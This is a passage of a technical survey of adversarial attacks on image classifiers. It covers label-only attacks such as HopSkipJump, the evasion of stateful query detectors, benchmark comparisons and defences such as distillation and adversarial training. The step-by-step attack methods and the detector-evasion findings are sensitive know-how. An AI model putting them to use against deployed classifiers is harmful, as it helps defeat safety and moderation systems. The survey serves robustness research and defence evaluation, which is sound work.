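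The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), stays close to the decision boundary, where labels change. It starts with an image that the network already misclassifies, however different it is from the original. Each round proposes a small random move that keeps roughly the same distance from the original, followed by a small step towards the original. If the network still misclassifies the result, the attack keeps the move. Otherwise it tries another. It adjusts the step sizes as it goes. The final perturbations were about as small as those of gradient-based attacks, but each query yields little information because the attack discards a failed move without recording its direction.

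HopSkipJump, from *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), uses failures as well as successes to estimate which way the boundary faces:

1. Add random noise to the original until the network misclassifies it. For a targeted attack, start from an image of the target class instead.
2. Bisect the line between this image and the original to find the boundary, and keep a point just on the misclassified side.
3. Submit nearby points in random directions. Add up the directions that give a wrong label and subtract those that give the correct one. The total points roughly straight across the boundary, away from the correct class.
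4. Take a step in that direction. If the new point isn't misclassified, halve the step until it is.
5. Return to step 2 with the new point.

For step 3, suppose the misclassified region lies to the right of a vertical boundary. The attacker tries the directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). The first two give a wrong label and the last two give the correct one. Adding the first pair and subtracting the second gives (2.8, 0), which points directly to the right.

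Step 4 moves away from the original so that the next bisection meets the boundary at a point closer to the original. For example, if the original is at (0, 0) and the network misclassifies everything above the line y = 1, the closest boundary point is (0, 1), at a distance of 1. Suppose the attack is at (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. A step of 1.41 straight up leads to (1, 2.41), and the line from there to the original crosses the boundary at (0.41, 1), at a distance of 1.08. A second round with a step of 0.77 reduces the distance to 1.03.

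*PopSkipJump* (2021) lists HopSkipJump's settings and adapts the attack to classifiers that give random answers. HopSkipJump's bisection stops when the interval is 1/d^1.5 of the distance to the original, where d is the number of input values. For Inception v3, that takes 28 queries. The number of random directions grows with the square root of the round number, so an attack that tries 100 in the first round tries 300 in the ninth. The attack therefore uses most of its queries to estimate the direction. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump does better than the Boundary Attack on defended MNIST networks with the same number of queries.

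Another family of label-only attacks searches over rays from the original image for the one that reaches the boundary in the shortest distance. Measuring every ray by bisection takes many queries. *ADBA* (2024) avoids this by testing two rays at the same distance from the image. If only one causes an error, that ray is better, and the comparison has taken two queries. Bisecting both rays to within a thousandth of their length would have taken 20.

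Work in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on reducing the number of queries this search needs. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses substitute models to guide the search, while *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the optimisation. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) estimates the sign of the gradient with fewer queries. *GuidedRay* (2026) is designed for targeted attacks and uses one or more real images of the target class to find promising directions. Labels still carry less information than scores, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger and harder to defend against.

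### Query limits and detection

The number of queries matters because services charge for them and limit how fast customers can send them. Ilyas and colleagues cite Clarifai, an image-recognition company that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, their median attack with full scores would cost about $22, and at one query per second it would take a little over three hours. The label-only version would cost about $6,500 and take a month. The Square Attack's average of 197 queries would fit within the free allowance. Price and speed limits can deter the most expensive attacks but do little against an efficient attacker who sees the scores.

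A service can also look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives. Gradient estimation, random search and boundary-following all submit long series of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a record of past queries to detect such series. As *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains, the detector stores recent queries in a buffer and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar to earlier ones. It then clears the buffer and needs k more queries before it starts checking again, so it can raise at most one alarm for every k + 1 queries. If k is 50, an NES attack of 11,550 queries could set off up to 226 alarms.

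Detection works less well against attacks that use substitute models. An attacker who trains a substitute on their own data may submit only the finished adversarial example, which leaves no series of queries to detect. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* therefore combines the detector with a separate defence against transfer. Jacobian-based augmentation does produce altered copies of earlier queries, but it spreads them over many starting images, and Papernot and colleagues point out that users working together could divide the queries.

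Later detectors needed less computation to compare queries or made the comparison harder to evade. Blacklight, for example, reduces each query to a set of fingerprints and rejects queries whose fingerprints match earlier ones too closely. Attackers first responded by applying simple transformations to make their queries look less alike. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) showed that attacks which adapt to the detector's behaviour succeed far more often than attacks that rely on these transformations. It tested them against four such systems, including Blacklight and the original 2019 detector. Several modified versions of the detectors also failed to stop the adaptive attacks.

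A stricter detector raises more false alarms, because honest customers also submit similar images, such as successive frames of a video or several shots of the same scene. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how many attack queries a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms. Until then, designers had mostly chosen the similarity threshold by trial and error.

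## How the attacks compare on undefended models

Most of the results so far come from the researchers who designed the attacks, and each group used its own networks, settings and measures of success. A fair comparison of white-box attacks needs the same network, the same images and, ideally, the same amount of computation. Carlini and Wagner met the first two conditions in 2016, when they compared their three attacks with the older ones.

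### The 2016 comparison

Carlini and Wagner used the first 1,000 test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had classified correctly. FGSM and the iterated sign method normally run at a fixed epsilon, so Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest epsilon that produced the target class. They counted an attack as successful no matter how large a change it needed.

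The table gives the average distance for target classes drawn at random. The averages cover only successful attacks, and the success rate was 100% unless the table gives another figure.

| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA, softmax version | 45 | 110 | 0% success |
| L0 | JSMA, logit version | 56 | 58 | 0% success |
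| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | Iterated sign method | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L-infinity | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

FGSM's 42% success rate on MNIST isn't directly comparable to the error rates of 89.4% to 99.9% that Goodfellow and colleagues reported for ten-digit classifiers, because they accepted any wrong digit, while Carlini and Wagner required a particular one. FGSM succeeded on every MNIST image when Carlini and Wagner counted only the easiest wrong class for each image, which is close to an untargeted attack, and on none when they counted only the hardest. Raising epsilon doesn't solve the problem, because it only moves the image further along the one direction that FGSM computes. If that path never enters the region that the network assigns to the target class,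 no value of epsilon will work.

The iterated sign method can change direction between steps, and it came close to Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack on the two smaller datasets. It did better in one case, the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, where its average distance was 0.0078 against their 0.0092, although their abstract describes the new attacks as "never worse" than earlier ones. The gap is only about a third of one brightness level, and part of it may be because their attack lowers its threshold by 10% at a time and stops at the first failure.

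On ImageNet, all three L-infinity attacks had the same average distance, 0.004, when any wrong class would do. That is one brightness level, the smallest possible change, so the test was too easy to separate them. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the average was about 1.5 brightness levels for a random target and 2.5 for the hardest of 100 sampled classes. These averages don't support their general claim that the attack could give an ImageNet picture any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel.

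DeepFool is missing from the table because it can't target a chosen class. Its average L2 distance on MNIST was 2.11, compared with 1.36 for Carlini and Wagner's attack with the easiest target. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.85 and 0.17, and for untargeted attacks on ImageNet they were 0.91 and 0.32. Carlini and Wagner describe their L0 and L2 perturbations as 2 to 10 times smaller than the best earlier ones, but on MNIST their L2 perturbations were only about 1.6 times smaller than DeepFool's.

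Carlini and Wagner's attacks improved most clearly on earlier attacks in L0 and L2. For L-infinity, most of the improvement over FGSM came from taking many steps, which the iterated sign method already did. The comparison did not hold the attacks to the same amount of computation, and Carlini and Wagner's used far more than most of the others.

### The same number of passes for every attack

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit on computation. The implementations came from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. Each could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. All the attacks were untargeted and used their default settings, except that the benchmark shortened the Carlini and Wagner attack to fit the limit and ran attacks with a fixed perturbation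 budget, such as FGSM and PGD, at a series of epsilons to find the smallest that worked.

To rank the attacks, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against epsilon and measure the area under the curve. A strong attack makes accuracy fall early, so its area is small. They compare it with the curve for an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. The score, called optimality, is

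(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*),

where ρ is the network's ordinary accuracy, A is the area for the attack, A\* is the area for the imaginary best attack, and ε₀ is the epsilon at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero.

Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ε₀ is 4 and A\* is their average, 2.5. If an attack finds perturbations of 1, 2.5, 3.5 and 6, the last counts as 4, because the measurement stops at ε₀. A is then 2.75, and the score is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or 83%. The attack would get the same score if it had failed on the fourth image. A score of 100% means only that no other tested attack did better, so a stronger attack could lower it.

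The next table gives scores for an undefended WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD (APGD) is PGD with momentum that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. Its targeted version tries several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. Where several libraries include the same attack, the table shows the best and worst implementations.

| Attack | L2, best | L2, worst | L-infinity, best | L-infinity, worst |
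|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (gradient scaled by length for L2) | 45.5% | 44.3% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 47.9% | 67.0% | one version |
| Basic iterative method | 97.4% | 34.2% | 98.4% | one version |
| PGD | 96.1% | 51.4% | 96.9% | 77.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.0% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 42.3% |
| DDN | 98.0% | 93.3% | L2 only | L2 only |
| FMN | 97.6% | 66.2% | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| APGD | 97.9% | 95.8% | 99.0% | 93.2% |
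| APGD, targeted version | 98.9% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The APGD row leaves out the version in the TorchAttacks library because its published score can't be right. That version made one forward pass, computed no gradients and fooled the network on 5.2% of the images, yet AttackBench gives it an L2 score of 66.2%. By the definition above, it should have scored close to zero. The error doesn't affect the top of the ranking, but it is a reason to be careful with the scores of attacks that rarely succeeded.

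For L2, Carlini and Wagner's attack is still within three points of the best, even in shortened form. For L-infinity, the basic iterative method is now far ahead of Carlini and Wagner's attack, reversing the 2016 order. Their L-infinity attack runs a new optimisation each time it lowers its threshold, so shortening the runs probably weakened it more than the L2 attack. Its better implementation scored from 0.6% to 94.9% on the benchmark's five CIFAR-10 networks, four of which had defences. This range suggests that the default settings suit some networks much better than others.

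The targeted version of APGD ranked first or tied for first on both distances, although the benchmark accepts any wrong class. An untargeted attack moves away from the correct class and may reach a boundary that isn't the nearest. Carlini and Wagner had already described untargeted attacks as faster but often less accurate than attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result. Scionis and colleagues use targets similarly, with the target only guiding the search and any misclassification found along the way counting as a success.

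For L0 on the same network, σ-zero scored 97.2%, FMN 87.5% and PGD₀ 51.0%. Cinà and colleagues list JSMA among the attacks in the benchmark but give no score for it. For L1, FMN and ALMA both scored 97%, and the L1 forms of APGD and PDPGD both scored 96%.

The benchmark's overall ranking averages these results with those from defended networks and includes ImageNet. σ-zero ranks first for L0, DDN for L2 and targeted APGD for L-infinity on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For L1, PDPGD leads on CIFAR-10 and APGD on ImageNet. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short account of the project, names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently do well.

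Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, as DDN does. None of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step size, and only a few of them use the Adam optimiser, which Carlini and Wagner used.

### One attack, several results

For many of these attacks, the choice of library affects the score more than the choice of method. Under the L2 norm, the best implementations of seven different attacks score between 96% and 99%, while the scores of the two implementations of the basic iterative method differ by 63 percentage points.

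Cinà and colleagues traced some of the gaps to particular lines of code. On CIFAR-10, the L1 version of APGD averaged 90.9% in its original implementation but only about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library. ART starts the attack from five random points instead of one. When the number of passes is limited, the restarts use them up at large epsilons before the attack can try smaller ones. ART's versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack also compute the gradients of two logits separately, although a single backward pass could compute the gradient of their difference.

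The inventors' own code isn't always best either. On ImageNet, the original APGD averaged 36.2% for L2 and 39.1% for L-infinity, while the version in another library, AdvLib, averaged 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss function. The original runs used cross-entropy, while AdvLib defaults to a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same if all the logits grow by the same factor. Other implementations crashed, such as DeepFool in TorchAttacks, which stops with an error if an image's label equals the number of classes.

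A test that uses one library and one group of settings can therefore give a very different ranking. Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, used ART to attack five small networks with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. DeepFool reduced the MNIST accuracy of two of the networks, LeNet and VGG11, by 93 percentage points each, while Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced it by only 6 and 2 points. On LeNet, PGD reduced accuracy by 1 point and FGSM by 11.

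These results reflect the settings more than the attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no distance limit, so it should eventually fool an undefended network on almost every image, as it did in 2016. A drop of 2 points suggests that it stopped long before it had finished. PGD with enough steps of a reasonable size normally does at least as much damage as FGSM at the same epsilon. Zarras et al. acknowledge that they didn't tune the settings for each network. Carlini and Wagner's attack computes a gradient at every step, so they are mistaken when they suggest that simple networks resisted it because it doesn't rely heavily on gradients.

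DeepFool came out ahead partly because it kept enlarging the perturbation until the label changed, while FGSM and PGD had to stay within a fixed epsilon. Comparing attacks only by the model's accuracy favors the attack that is allowed to change the image most.

### Running time

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner estimated that their L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks for those distances, but only about 10 times slower than the iterated sign method. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than a version of JSMA that they had made 50 times faster. They declined to publish exact times because their versions of FGSM and the L2 attack processed many images at once on a graphics processor and the others didn't, so the times would have reflected the programming as much as the method. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

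AttackBench shows how large that effect can be. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, PGD took 2.8 times as long in the Foolbox library as in AdvLib, for the same number of passes. For Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack, ART took 11 times as long as AdvLib and found worse perturbations.

Shumilin's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Evasion Attacks Against On-Device Violent Image Classification Deep Learning Models*, gives times for single images on more recent networks. The targets were SwiftFormer-S and RepViT-M1.1, two networks small enough to run on a phone, retrained to recognise violent images. The test used 100 violent images, ART's implementations of the attacks and an L-infinity limit of 0.015, or about three brightness levels, which didn't apply to JSMA because it is an L0 attack.

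| Attack | Success on SwiftFormer-S | Success on RepViT-M1.1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87% | 100% | 0.03 |
| DeepFool | 90% | 88% | 0.3 |
| APGD | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100% | 130 |
| JSMA | 13% | 3% | 5 |
| HopSkipJump (labels only) | 34% | 77% | 330 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack took over 4,000 times as long as FGSM and about 30 times as long as APGD, probably in part because ART's code is slow. But it found smaller changes, with an average L-infinity distance of 0.006, while APGD used the full 0.015 allowed.

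DeepFool's success rates may understate its strength, because it minimises L2 distance and Shumilin enforced the limit by clipping its finished images, which can undo a successful change. With only 100 images, a gap of a few points between two attacks is weak evidence that one is stronger.

### Choosing an attack

FGSM needs the least computation to produce many altered images, for example during training, but it gives a poor estimate of how small a perturbation could be. Other attacks give better estimates with a few dozen passes. In AttackBench, the trust region attack, a 2018 method that adjusts its step size as it goes, scored 84.9% for L-infinity on the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 10 forward and 14 backward passes. FGSM scored 56.2% and needed 40 forward and 20 backward passes because the benchmark had to repeat it at different epsilons. For L2, the trust region attack scored 87.6%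 with 54 forward and 27 backward passes, while DeepFool scored 67.2% with about 80 of each.

σ-zero has the strongest results in AttackBench for changing as few values as possible. VFGA, a greedy alternative, took about a fifth of the time on the undefended CIFAR-10 network but scored only 66.9%. JSMA is now mainly of historical interest. Judging by the tests described earlier, the sparse attacks based on random search are a better choice when the limit is a fixed number of pixels and all three colours of each pixel may change.

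DDN and FMN are good choices for finding the smallest L2 change with limited computation. Carlini and Wagner's attack gives similar results and takes longer, but its κ setting is useful when the image must fool a second network.

For a fixed L-infinity limit, the targeted version of APGD has the best record, and the basic iterative method is close behind on undefended networks. Stronger attacks may still be possible. Frank-Wolfe attacks move towards the most promising point of the allowed region at each step, so they stay inside it without projection. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that the plain Frank-Wolfe attack reduced accuracy more than PGD on all three types of model and both datasets in its tests.

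An attacker who needs one particular wrong class can't rely on AttackBench's ranking, because any misclassification counted as a success in every run. The 2016 comparison is more relevant to that goal, even though it is old and its attacks used unequal amounts of computation. In it, FGSM reached a randomly chosen class on only 2% of the ImageNet pictures, while the iterated sign method did so on 99%, which is a strong reason to avoid FGSM for targeted attacks.

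## How the attacks fare against defences

A good attack fools an undefended network almost every time. If it fails on a defended one, the network may be robust, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples that exist. Defensive distillation, a prominent early defence, looked almost unbeatable because the attacks of the time missed such examples.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues, who also designed JSMA, proposed defensive distillation for protecting any feed-forward network. It uses a version of softmax with a temperature, T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities. A higher temperature evens them out. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, but 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 at a temperature of 5. The defence has four steps:

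1. Train a network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and save its probabilities as "soft labels". The soft label for a handwritten 7 might be 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same size on the soft labels, still at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1 to classify new images.

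Soft labels carry information about which digits resemble each other. This information was meant to keep the second network from overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie. On MNIST, the reported success rate of attacks fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

Carlini and Wagner traced the fall to the size of the logits. During training, softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Step 4 removes this division but leaves the logits large. If the correct class's logit would normally be 5 higher than another class's, it is now about 500 higher, and the other class has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit numbers that networks normally use can't represent positive values smaller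 than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability and its derivatives to zero.

Dividing the logits by 100 again would restore the derivatives without changing any labels, because the largest logit would still be the largest. The rescaled network would therefore have exactly the same adversarial examples as the distilled one. Large logits can keep an attack from finding adversarial examples but can't remove them.

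The rounding stopped most of the older attacks. When the derivatives are zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged and the softmax version of JSMA can't rank the pixels. L-BFGS also stalls when the program computes the target class's probability before taking the logarithm, because the probability gets rounded to zero. In exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy for the target class would still have a usable slope. L-BFGS works again if the attacker divides the logits by T or switches to the logit margin.

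Carlini and Wagner give the same reason for DeepFool's failure, which implies that they ran it on probabilities. On logits, the larger scale would multiply the gap between two classes and the gradient of that gap by the same factor, so DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary would not change.

Rounding doesn't affect the logit version of JSMA. Carlini and Wagner argue that this version fails because it gives too much weight to changes in very unlikely classes, and that distillation magnifies this flaw. But scale alone can't explain the failure, because multiplying all the logits by 100 would multiply the score of every pair of pixels by 10,000 without changing any signs, so JSMA would pick the same pixels. Distillation must also have changed the logits relative to one another. Carlini and Wagner also couldn't explain why FGSM still fails after the attacker divides the logits by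 T.

Small modifications to JSMA were enough to break defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T, took derivatives of the resulting probabilities, and chose one pixel at a time by its effect on the target class minus its effect on the others. On a distilled network, the modified attack produced the target class for 96.4% of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. The distilled network was if anything easier to fool, though Carlini and Wagner had designed the modifications for it.

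Carlini and Wagner next developed L0, L2 and L-infinity attacks, which needed no changes because they use the logit margin and adjust the constant c to the scale of the logits. All three succeeded on every image. The table compares the average distances for randomly chosen targets.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
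| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That conclusion fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the L2 and L-infinity distances between original and adversarial images by about 80%. Even then, the L-infinity distance on CIFAR-10 was only 0.023, or about six brightness levels. On MNIST, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had no visible effect on the L2 distance (a correlation of −0.05).

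Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial images on an ordinary network, with a large confidence margin (κ = 40), and these images also fooled the distilled network. They recommend this transfer test for any new defence, because it works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

### Obfuscated gradients

Distillation turned out to be one of many defences that relied on gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They describe three kinds of obfuscated gradients and an attack on each.

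Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so a small change to the pixel usually has no effect and the derivative is zero. The attacker runs the real encoding to get the network's output, but computes the derivatives using a smooth approximation of it. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack was much weaker, or failed entirely, when they also used the approximation to compute the output.

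Some defences clean up the image before classifying it, for instance with JPEG compression. The attacker can compute the gradient at the cleaned image and apply it to the original, as if the cleaning had changed nothing. Each step is slightly wrong, but the cleaned image looks so much like the original that the errors tend to average out over many steps.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that behave randomly. One defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it with a border of random width. An attack reduced its accuracy to zero without trying every random choice, by averaging the gradients from a random sample of them at each step. This method is called expectation over transformation. The defence's designers had thought an attack on a large number of the choices would be "computationally impossible".

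Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a long chain of calculations. If each of 100 stages halves the derivative, the final derivative is about 10³⁰ times too small. An attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through the chain by searching only among images that the chain would leave unchanged.

The table shows four of the defences. The reported figures come from the original evaluations, in which the attacks were too weak.

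| Defence | Data | Reported robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Image cleaning by several methods | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with the closest image that a generator can produce. Defense-GAN would offer no protection if it always found the closest image, because the generator can produce adversarial examples. In practice, its search is imperfect, which disrupted the attack and limited its success rate to 45%.

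Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no distance limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling near an image finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- Raising epsilon doesn't raise the success rate.

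The original evaluation of thermometer encoding already showed one of these signs. When its designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from another network. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for PGD training without the encoding. They warn that the five signs may not reveal every case.

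### Training on adversarial examples

The two ICLR defences that didn't obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had made this practical with FGSM. They gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + η, y).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that training a maxout network on FGSM examples, recomputed as the network changed, reduced its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size, epsilon, helped very little because random changes rarely give the network a difficult image to learn from. The error was 86.2% when every pixel was shifted up or down by epsilon at random, and 90.4% when the shifts were drawn evenly from the range between −epsilon and epsilon.

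Adversarial examples made on the original network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from attacking it directly. This suggests some gradient masking. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites later work which found that gradient masking was the main source of the robustness from single-step adversarial training.

A network can also learn to recognise the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that networks trained on FGSM examples became much more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, an effect called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, which is simple and predictable enough for the network to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when the researchers used attacks that don't depend on the correct label, and they advise against measuring robustness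 with FGSM.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without the correct labels and argues that it is a natural result of single-step training. Such training weakens the relation between the gradient at the original image and the loss farther from that image. At some small values of epsilon, the FGSM step lowered the loss, which makes an image easier to classify.

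### PGD training

Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples instead. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over images of [ the maximum over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where no entry of δ may exceed epsilon in size. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then lowers the loss on the images that PGD found. If the loss at the true maximum is low enough for an image, no attack within epsilon can change its label.

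PGD might miss the maximum loss, in which case the network trains on the wrong images. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient attacks won't do much better, though it can't rule out a rare peak that every search missed.

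PGD training needs large networks because the decision boundary has to go around a box of images instead of a single point. Small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class, even when they could learn to classify unaltered images well.

On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.3, the adversarially trained network was 98.8% accurate on unaltered images and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 8/255, it was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. With ordinary training, the same architecture was 95.2% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, about eight points higher than with adversarial training.

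Training a network against L-infinity attacks doesn't make it robust to every kind of change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that several networks trained this way fell below 10% accuracy when sparse attacks changed 20 pixels.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD training takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training, so researchers keep returning to single-step methods, which can fail suddenly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 and tested it after each epoch, or pass through the training data. The network's accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch while it continued to resist FGSM, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

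Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between one save and the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0. FGSM no longer pointed towards adversarial examples, so the network was effectively training on ordinary images. Accuracy under a weaker attack of three small PGD steps rose to 86%, so testing with that attack alone would not have revealed the collapse.

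The training loss does almost nothing to push the network back towards robustness. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness.

Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops too far. Combined with a single-step method that keeps the outputs for an image and its altered version close together, this prevented collapse in every run. Without the resets, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The remedy doesn't work with plain FGSM training because the running average eventually drifts too. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the dataset, the combined method slightly outperformed a multi-step method with about half the computation.

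### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Researchers now usually test new defences with AutoAttack, which has no settings for them to get wrong. It combines two versions of Auto-PGD, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and the Square Attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools images 4 to 6. Robust accuracy is 60% against the first attack alone, 70% against the second alone, and 40% against both.

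The combination guards against some of the failures described above. The Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. One version of Auto-PGD uses a ratio of logit differences, so a defence can't stop it just by enlarging the logits.

A fixed set of attacks still isn't enough to test every defence, because a designer may find a way to stop these four without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues therefore call for adaptive attacks, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. The attacker might replace a non-differentiable step or average over the defence's random choices, as in the ICLR study.

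The public leaderboard RobustBench tests defences with AutoAttack but also accepts results from adaptive attacks, to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found. It generally admits only defences with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, though it makes an exception for those that offer a mathematical guarantee. These rules exclude the main sources of obfuscated gradients.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

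*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained RobustBench networks with ordinary ones. The table shows the network with the highest robust accuracy in each category as of July 2026. The last column gives the accuracy of the best ordinary classifier on unaltered images.

| Data and limit | Under AutoAttack | On unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
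| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10 with the usual L-infinity limit, this is about 30 points better than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, and AutoAttack is a harder test than the 20 steps of PGD they used. But all four networks in the table date from 2024, and the leaderboard had no newer models.

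Part of the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary classifiers comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 under L2 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. These averages are approximate because about half the comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one.

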